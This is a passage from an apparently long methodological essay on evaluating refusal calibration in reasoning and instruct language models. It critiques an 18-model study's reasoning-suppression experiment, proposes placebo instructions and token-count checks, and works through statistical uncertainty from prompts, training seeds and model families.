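Missing traces also seem to have been common before anyone asked the models to stop reasoning. Seven models answering 200 prompts in each of three runs should have produced 4,200 responses, but the study classified only 2,844 traces. Some prompts appeared in more than one run, but counting them only once explains just part of the shortfall.

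The study attributes o4-mini's compliance to its "dedicated thinking block that can be toggled via API". This appears to be wrong. According to Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI models before GPT-5.1 don't support an effort setting of "none". These models include o4-mini, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Users can reduce reasoning in these three models but can't turn it off.

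A model whose reasoning can't be turned off might still skip it on a particular prompt. The UK AISI page notes that GPT-5.6 models sometimes use no reasoning tokens on prompts they judge easy, even at high effort. o4-mini may have done the same when told not to reason, but only a count of its reasoning tokens could show this. OpenAI hides the reasoning text but reports the exact token count with each response. The researchers used such counts to check that GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did no hidden reasoning, but they report none for the suppression experiment.

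Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite problem: it may not have been reasoning in the first place. Google (2025) introduced it as a hybrid model, and Google's API leaves thinking on by default. But OpenRouter's May tutorial, *Gemini 2.5 Flash API* (2026), says thinking is off through OpenRouter unless the user requests it. OpenRouter had described the standard preview version the same way.

The 18-model study doesn't mention requesting it. The paper gives the share of deliberative traces for the other six models but not for Gemini, as we would expect if Gemini returned none. In that case, the change of −0.02 would show only that the instruction had little effect on a model that was already answering directly, not whether Gemini's safety is in the weights. The family comparison would also need reinterpreting, because the gap of −0.13 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash would be between two models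 that both answered without a trace.

If o4-mini kept reasoning and Gemini never started, the experiment had no compliers. The effect among compliers would then be undefined, because its formula would divide by zero.

### Repairing the experiment

The most useful addition is a placebo instruction, which resembles the real one in length and tone but doesn't mention reasoning. For "Answer directly without step-by-step reasoning", a suitable placebo might be "Answer plainly without headings or bulleted lists". Both tell the model to answer, and both forbid something. The evaluator then compares the real instruction with the placebo, not with the normal run. In this invented example, the total drop matches o4-mini's:

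- No instruction: Cal 0.45
- Placebo instruction: Cal 0.27
- Told not to reason: Cal 0.22

Adding an instruction of any kind accounts for 0.18 of the drop, and only 0.05 could be due to lost reasoning.

Researchers in other areas already use such controls. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of whether small coding models can repair their own errors, paired each informative prompt with a placebo with the same structure but no useful content. A difference from the baseline alone doesn't count as evidence that the content mattered. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing false correlations. Its placebo, of about the same length, asked only for a clear, well-formatted answer. Both reminders changed internal features related to structure and instructions, but only the real one substantially strengthened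 those related to causal reasoning.

A placebo prompt can itself affect the results. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) studied how models internally represent whether a statement is true. Two irrelevant prompts of the same length as the real instruction also shifted the measurements, though by less. If the real instruction had been compared only with no instruction, that shift would have been attributed to the instruction's content.

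No placebo instruction can match the real one in everything except reasoning, so the evaluator should also try several wordings. In a test on science questions, Wharton Generative AI Labs gave o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash a blunter instruction: "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." On a harmful request, the second sentence would press the model to comply. A more neutral wording might be "Respond without reasoning first, whether you help or decline". If both wordings reduce reasoning equally but only the blunt one lowers Cal, the pressure to answer is probably the cause.

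Reasoning-token counts show whether any of these instructions worked. The evaluator should record them for every response, including the normal and placebo runs, because a model that wasn't reasoning to begin with can't be a complier. The check is simple when a provider reports the counts. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash problems while trying to deactivate thinking*, a reply to Belen_Cebrian noted that the response data contained no thought-token count once the thinking budget was zero.

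The evaluator should compare all the responses under each instruction and use the counts to judge how much reasoning the instruction removed. Comparing only the responses with a count of zero to the normal run would be a mistake, because a model is more likely to skip its reasoning on easy prompts, so the remaining set would be easier than the original one.

For models like o4-mini, lowering the reasoning effort setting from high to low is a useful further test because it doesn't change the prompt. It can't show how the model behaves with no reasoning at all, but if Cal fell steadily with the token count, that would be better evidence of a runtime effect than a drop after an instruction not to reason.

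The normal run also needs repeating. The seven baselines in the experiment each come from a single run, and they differ from the same models' three-run averages by 0.02 to 0.06. With the average as the baseline, R1's drop shrinks from 0.22 to 0.16 and QwQ's grows from 0.02 to 0.07. The averages include other prompts, so they aren't a better baseline, but they show how much a single score can vary. Running the same prompts several times under every instruction would be better. The evaluator would need to turn off response caching first, because a cache returns the stored answer and makes the model look perfectly stable. The 18-model study used cached responses for prompts that appeared in more than one run.

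Finally, the evaluator should report both refusal rates under each instruction, which the study doesn't do for the suppressed runs. Suppose o4-mini normally refuses 96% of harmful requests and 51% of harmless ones, for a Cal of 0.45. Its score could have fallen to 0.22 in several ways:

| Hypothetical result after the instruction | Harmful-refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
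| Misses more harmful requests | 73% | 51% | 0.22 |
| Refuses more harmless requests | 96% | 74% | 0.22 |
| Refuses less of everything | 60% | 38% | 0.22 |

We would expect the third pattern if "answer directly" made the model more likely to answer. The second would count against that explanation, since an instruction that does this shouldn't also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

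## Drawing conclusions from a few models

The 18-model study compared five pairs of models, and at most two of its models stopped reasoning when told to. Even if those comparisons had no confounders or measurement error, a developer with a different model would still need to know whether the results apply to their model.

The conclusions a study can support depend on what the researchers sampled. They tested some of the possible prompts, one training run of each model, and a few of the existing model families. Training a model by the same recipe with a different random seed would have produced slightly different weights. Different prompts, training runs or families could have changed the result, and each of these matters for a different question.

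| Question | What the researchers sampled | What reduces the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Do o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini differ on requests like these? | Prompts | More prompts |
| Would OpenAI get the same gap if it trained both models again? | Training runs | More runs of each recipe |
| Do reasoning models usually differ from instruct models in this way? | Model families | More families |

Testing a model on more prompts gives a more precise measurement of the same weights. It can't show how models from a new training run or another developer would have behaved, so researchers can be almost certain about the models they tested and still know little about others.

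### Uncertainty from the prompts

Current guidance on error bars is mostly about prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. A claim about harmful requests in general needs this wider interval. The 18-model study's intervals are of this type, since the researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling the prompts. They extend about 0.07 either side of each Cal difference.

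Miller's formula shows what lies behind 0.14, the smallest Cal difference that the study can reliably detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference

A minimum of 0.14 therefore implies a standard error of 0.05. That is also the standard error of R1's own Cal, given 100 harmful prompts with 85% refused and 100 harmless prompts with 14% refused:

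√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 100) = 0.05

If two models like R1 answered different prompts, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be √2 times that of one model's score, and the minimum detectable difference would be 0.20. Giving both models the same prompts reduces the standard error, because the same prompts tend to be difficult for both and this shared difficulty cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as that of one model's score. A minimum detectable difference of 0.14 is therefore reasonable for a typical pair.

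Individual pairs can deviate from the rule. Over three runs, Qwen3 Thinking and Instruct differed on 40 of 300 harmful prompts and 100 of 300 harmless ones. At these rates, the minimum detectable difference is about 0.19 for one run, compared with 0.22 without pairing, and about 0.11 for all three runs together.

The minimum detectable difference is for planning a test, not for judging its results. The study treats the Gemini gap of −0.13 as indistinguishable from zero, partly because it is smaller than 0.14. But 0.14 is the minimum detectable difference for one run, and the gap comes from three. Even in one run, a measured gap of more than about 0.10 (1.96 × 0.05) would be statistically significant. The Gemini interval included zero in two of the three runs, but the pooled interval, −0.20 to −0.06, did not. The gap is probably real on prompts like these. However, the runs shared about 15%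 of their prompts and reused the stored answers, so the pooled interval may be slightly too narrow.

Sampling several responses to each prompt also helps. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten cuts the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Setting the temperature to 0, as the 18-model study did, is not a substitute. It hides the variation between responses but can increase the variation between questions, because a prompt that a model would refuse 60% of the time then counts as always refused. In another of Miller's examples, the variation between questions triples.

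*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), likewise advises evaluators to balance the number of items and trials against their budget. It excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results, so it offers little help in deciding what five pairs of models can show.

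### Uncertainty from the training run

When Latif and colleagues tested their GRPO-trained model twice, it scored above the original model in one test and below it in the other. The weights had not changed, so the reversal came from the evaluation, not from training. With eight responses per prompt, the difference between the two models was −0.2 points (95% interval −1.9 to +1.6).

Their most successful retrained model had an unsafe rate 5.5 points lower than the original's, with an interval of 3.5 to 7.6 points. They acknowledge that they trained each version only once, so the interval describes one set of weights, and they couldn't measure how much the improvement would vary with a different training seed.

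*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of variation in 150 models with 1 billion weights each. For each of 25 sets of pretraining data, the researchers took three base models pretrained with different seeds and made two safety-trained versions of each, using the same training examples in a different order. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

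The choice of pretraining data explained 49% of the variation in this rate between models. The pretraining run explained 32%, and the order of the later training examples explained 19%. About half of the variation therefore came from chance differences between training runs. A single model's rate typically differed from the average for models trained on the same data by 3.4 percentage points. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model trained on each, they ranked the datasets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

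Chance also affected which attacks worked. The most effective attack template on one model remained the most effective in 67% of cases after a new safety-training run, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A list of prompts that defeat one checkpoint may therefore reflect that checkpoint more than the recipe used to train it.

These results give a rough estimate of how much the Olmo 3 models' scores might vary between training seeds. Think and Instruct share a base model, so only the variation from later training should matter. In Chang and colleagues' models, that variation is about 2.1 points per model, or 3.0 points for the difference between two models. The final Think and Instruct models differed by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate, so the smaller gap is not much larger than what a change of seed might produce. The estimate may be too high for the Olmo 3 models,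 because they have far lower unsafe rates, and low rates usually vary less. But the published intervals for those gaps don't account for variation between seeds at all.

The results of fine-tuning can vary even more. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Some of that range comes from random sampling of the responses. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every combination, so one seed would have been enough to detect this large effect, but not to compare two datasets that differed by 5 percentage points.

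Over-refusal may vary more between training runs than refusal of harmful requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three safety-training recipes on Qwen3-8B. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe responses to harmful requests, but 6.5 and 8.0 points on two tests of over-refusal. Two seeds are too few to estimate the variation well. Still, Cal includes both kinds of error, so it could vary more between training runs than a score based on harmful requests alone.

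### Uncertainty from the model families

To learn about reasoning models in general, we have to count each family as one observation, however many prompts its models answered. The five Cal differences are +0.17, +0.03, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.13. Their mean is −0.10 and their standard deviation is 0.21. The 95% interval for the average family is:

−0.10 ± 2.78 × 0.21 / √5, or about −0.36 to +0.16

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A developer with a new pair of models needs a different interval, which also allows for how far one family can be from the average:

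−0.10 ± 2.78 × 0.21 × √(1 + 1/5), or about −0.73 to +0.53

| What the interval covers | 95% interval for the Cal difference |
|---|---|
| o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, on similar prompts | −0.43 to −0.30 |
| The average family | −0.36 to +0.16 |
| One new family | −0.73 to +0.53 |

The study therefore measured the gap between the two OpenAI models quite precisely, but it doesn't show whether reasoning models are better or worse calibrated on average. In a new model family, the gap could take almost any plausible value.

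Judging by the study's own intervals, the choice of prompts accounts for about 3% of the variance among the five differences, so even unlimited prompts would narrow the interval for the average family by less than 2%.

The two family intervals assume that differences between families follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to check this. The assumption matters most for the interval for a new family, which depends on how common extreme families are. The intervals also assume that the five families are independent draws from the families we want to know about.

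A signed-rank test avoids the assumption of normality. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and asks how often random signs would produce a result at least as lopsided. Five differences can have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations of signs, all equally likely if there is no effect. The most extreme results are all five positive and all five negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is:

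2 / 32 = 0.0625

With five pairs, the test can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, even if every reasoning model is far worse than its instruct counterpart. Six pairs could give a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.03, but only if all six differences were in the same direction.

The 18-model study reports signed-rank p-values of 0.44 to 0.63 across its three runs. Applying the test to the average differences gives a p-value of 14/32, or 0.44. These values are not evidence that reasoning has no effect, and the researchers say that five pairs are too few for the test. They also compared reasoning and instruct models as two unpaired groups, which gave p-values of 0.031, 0.080 and 0.142. That test has more observations, but it treats every model as independent, even though OpenAI made three of the seven reasoning models in the main comparison and Alibaba made two.

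### Why families are not independent

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes pseudo-replication in a public leaderboard of more than 4,000 language models. Many of the entries are modified copies of a few base models, so treating each entry as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. A model's contributor explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than its architecture did. The leaderboard measures capability, but a developer's habits could affect safety scores in the same way.

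Two of the five families in the 18-model study are from Alibaba's Qwen team. If we average their differences into one observation, leaving four in total, the mean is still −0.10, but the interval widens to −0.45 to +0.24, and the smallest possible signed-rank p-value rises to 2/16, or 0.125. Combining the two Qwen families is probably too strict, since their results were quite different (+0.03 and −0.22), but treating them as fully independent is probably too lenient.

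DeepSeek's six original R1 students were all trained on one teacher's data, so testing all six tells us more about DeepSeek's recipe than about distillation in general. Models from different developers can also be related, because developers reuse public safety data. WildJailbreak, for example, supplied prompts for SafeChain and is part of the safety training that Chang and colleagues used. Wang found that evaluation noise was very uniform across models and suspects this is because developers use similar data and methods.

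If related families have similar results, the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated interval. The choice of families can also bias the mean, and the interval does not correct for that bias. Researchers usually test popular models available through an API, which may have had more safety training than most models.

### What a few models can show

A small sample can refute a universal claim. The OpenAI pair, for example, refutes the claim that reasoning models are always better calibrated than instruct models from the same developer. Because that claim covers every released pair, variation between families and training runs is irrelevant, and the only reasons to doubt the counterexample are the prompts and the scoring. The OpenAI gap is about 11 standard errors from zero, far too large to be the kind of chance difference an investigator would eventually find by checking many pairs.

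The five pairs also show that the differences vary between families, since the choice of prompts explains very little of the spread. The effect of reasoning may not vary as much, because each pair has its own confounders.

A controlled intervention on a single model can show that an effect exists in that model. If removing the reasoning trace changes the model's refusals, and nothing else changed, the trace affects its refusals on those prompts. The result doesn't show how common or how large the effect is in other models.

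Cal changed by −0.23 for o4-mini and by −0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two models that reportedly stopped reasoning. By Wang's rule, each change has a standard error of about 0.05, so the 95% interval for the difference between them is about 0.07 to 0.35. The instruction probably did affect the two models differently. If both had really stopped reasoning, and the instruction had no other effect, this difference would refute the claim that runtime reasoning contributes equally to every model's safety.

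Finding that one of two reasoning models depends on its traces would not show that half of all reasoning models do. The exact 95% interval for that share runs from about 1% to 99%. Comparing two models also could not show why their results differed, because OpenAI and Google differ in training data, safety policies and much else, any of which could be responsible.

### Remedies and their costs

Repeating a measurement is easy, but it often doesn't reduce the uncertainty that matters most. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, studied language models that rate how appropriately language learners express themselves. Repeated ratings from the same setup agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94. Reliability fell to 0.74 when the choice of rating model and prompt counted as sources of error. Using more models and prompts improved reliability the most, and repeating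 the ratings improved it the least.

The best way to support claims about reasoning models in general is to test more families. If the standard deviation stays at 0.21, a study would need about 35 independent families for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.10. Testing a pair through an API costs little, but there may not be 35 well-matched, unrelated pairs. Li and colleagues' sample of 32 models covered only 13 families. A developer with a new pair would still have to test it directly, because even with an unlimited number of families, the interval for one new family would extend about 0.41 either side of the average.

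An investigator needs several random seeds to support a claim about a training recipe. Using three base models instead of one reduced the typical error in Chang and colleagues' experiment from 3.4 points to 2.0. Each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 15,000 hours on an A100 GPU. An investigator studying the effect of reasoning training on one checkpoint can repeat only the later training, which takes far less compute. To test whether the result holds for other pretraining runs, the investigator can use public collections like the one Chang and colleagues started from, which has three runs for each dataset.

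Saving intermediate checkpoints during training takes almost no extra work. Comparing them shows whether a safety gap persists or appears only at the step where training happened to stop. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints also reduces noise. When Wang compared two training runs on a coding test, averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. But checkpoints from one run share a seed, so they can't replace separate runs with different seeds.

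Varying the dose of a training ingredient can provide stronger evidence from a single starting checkpoint. For example, an investigator might train five students with reasoning traces in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their examples. If the dose had no effect, all 120 possible orderings of the five safety scores would be equally likely. Scores that rose at every step, or fell at every step, would then have a p-value of 2/120, or about 0.017, which is lower than five family pairs can give. This design requires five training runs, and the result applies only to that checkpoint and recipe. The effect may also be a jump instead of a steady trend, like the abrupt switch to writing traces in Boizard and colleagues' students.

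Statistical models can combine these sources of uncertainty in one analysis. A simple version for Cal differences is:

measured difference = overall average + family deviation + training-run deviation + prompt noise

Treating the family deviation as a random effect assumes that the tested families are a sample from a wider population, so the interval for the overall average reflects how much families vary. Hardy and colleagues used random effects for contributors and architectures, and NIST recommends related statistical models for questions of varying difficulty. HiBayES, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, handles data with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subject areas.

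These statistical models can use existing data, but they can't make up for missing data. With one training run per model, the analysis can't separate the training-run deviation from the family deviation. Five families also give an imprecise estimate of how much families vary. Their standard deviation is 0.21, with a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.60. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) suggests running a small pilot study to estimate each source of error, then using the estimates to decide what to add.

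Fixing predictions in advance requires only time, and it prevents researchers from choosing whichever pair, metric or subset of prompts gives the most striking result. Chang and colleagues fixed each prediction and the rule for interpreting its result before the experiment, and reported their other findings as exploratory. Anyone repeating the 18-model study could state beforehand which pairs they expect to favour the instruct model and by how much.

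Researchers who want to show that two variants are equally safe should also decide in advance how small a difference they will ignore. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits and compares two samples from the same model to check that the method doesn't find differences where none exist. The QwQ pair, with an interval of −0.03 to +0.08, would count as equivalent under a limit of 0.10 but not 0.05. The same paper cites an estimate that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error reported for the QwQ pair were half its true size, the corrected interval would be about −0.08 to +0.14, and the pair would not count as equivalent under either limit.
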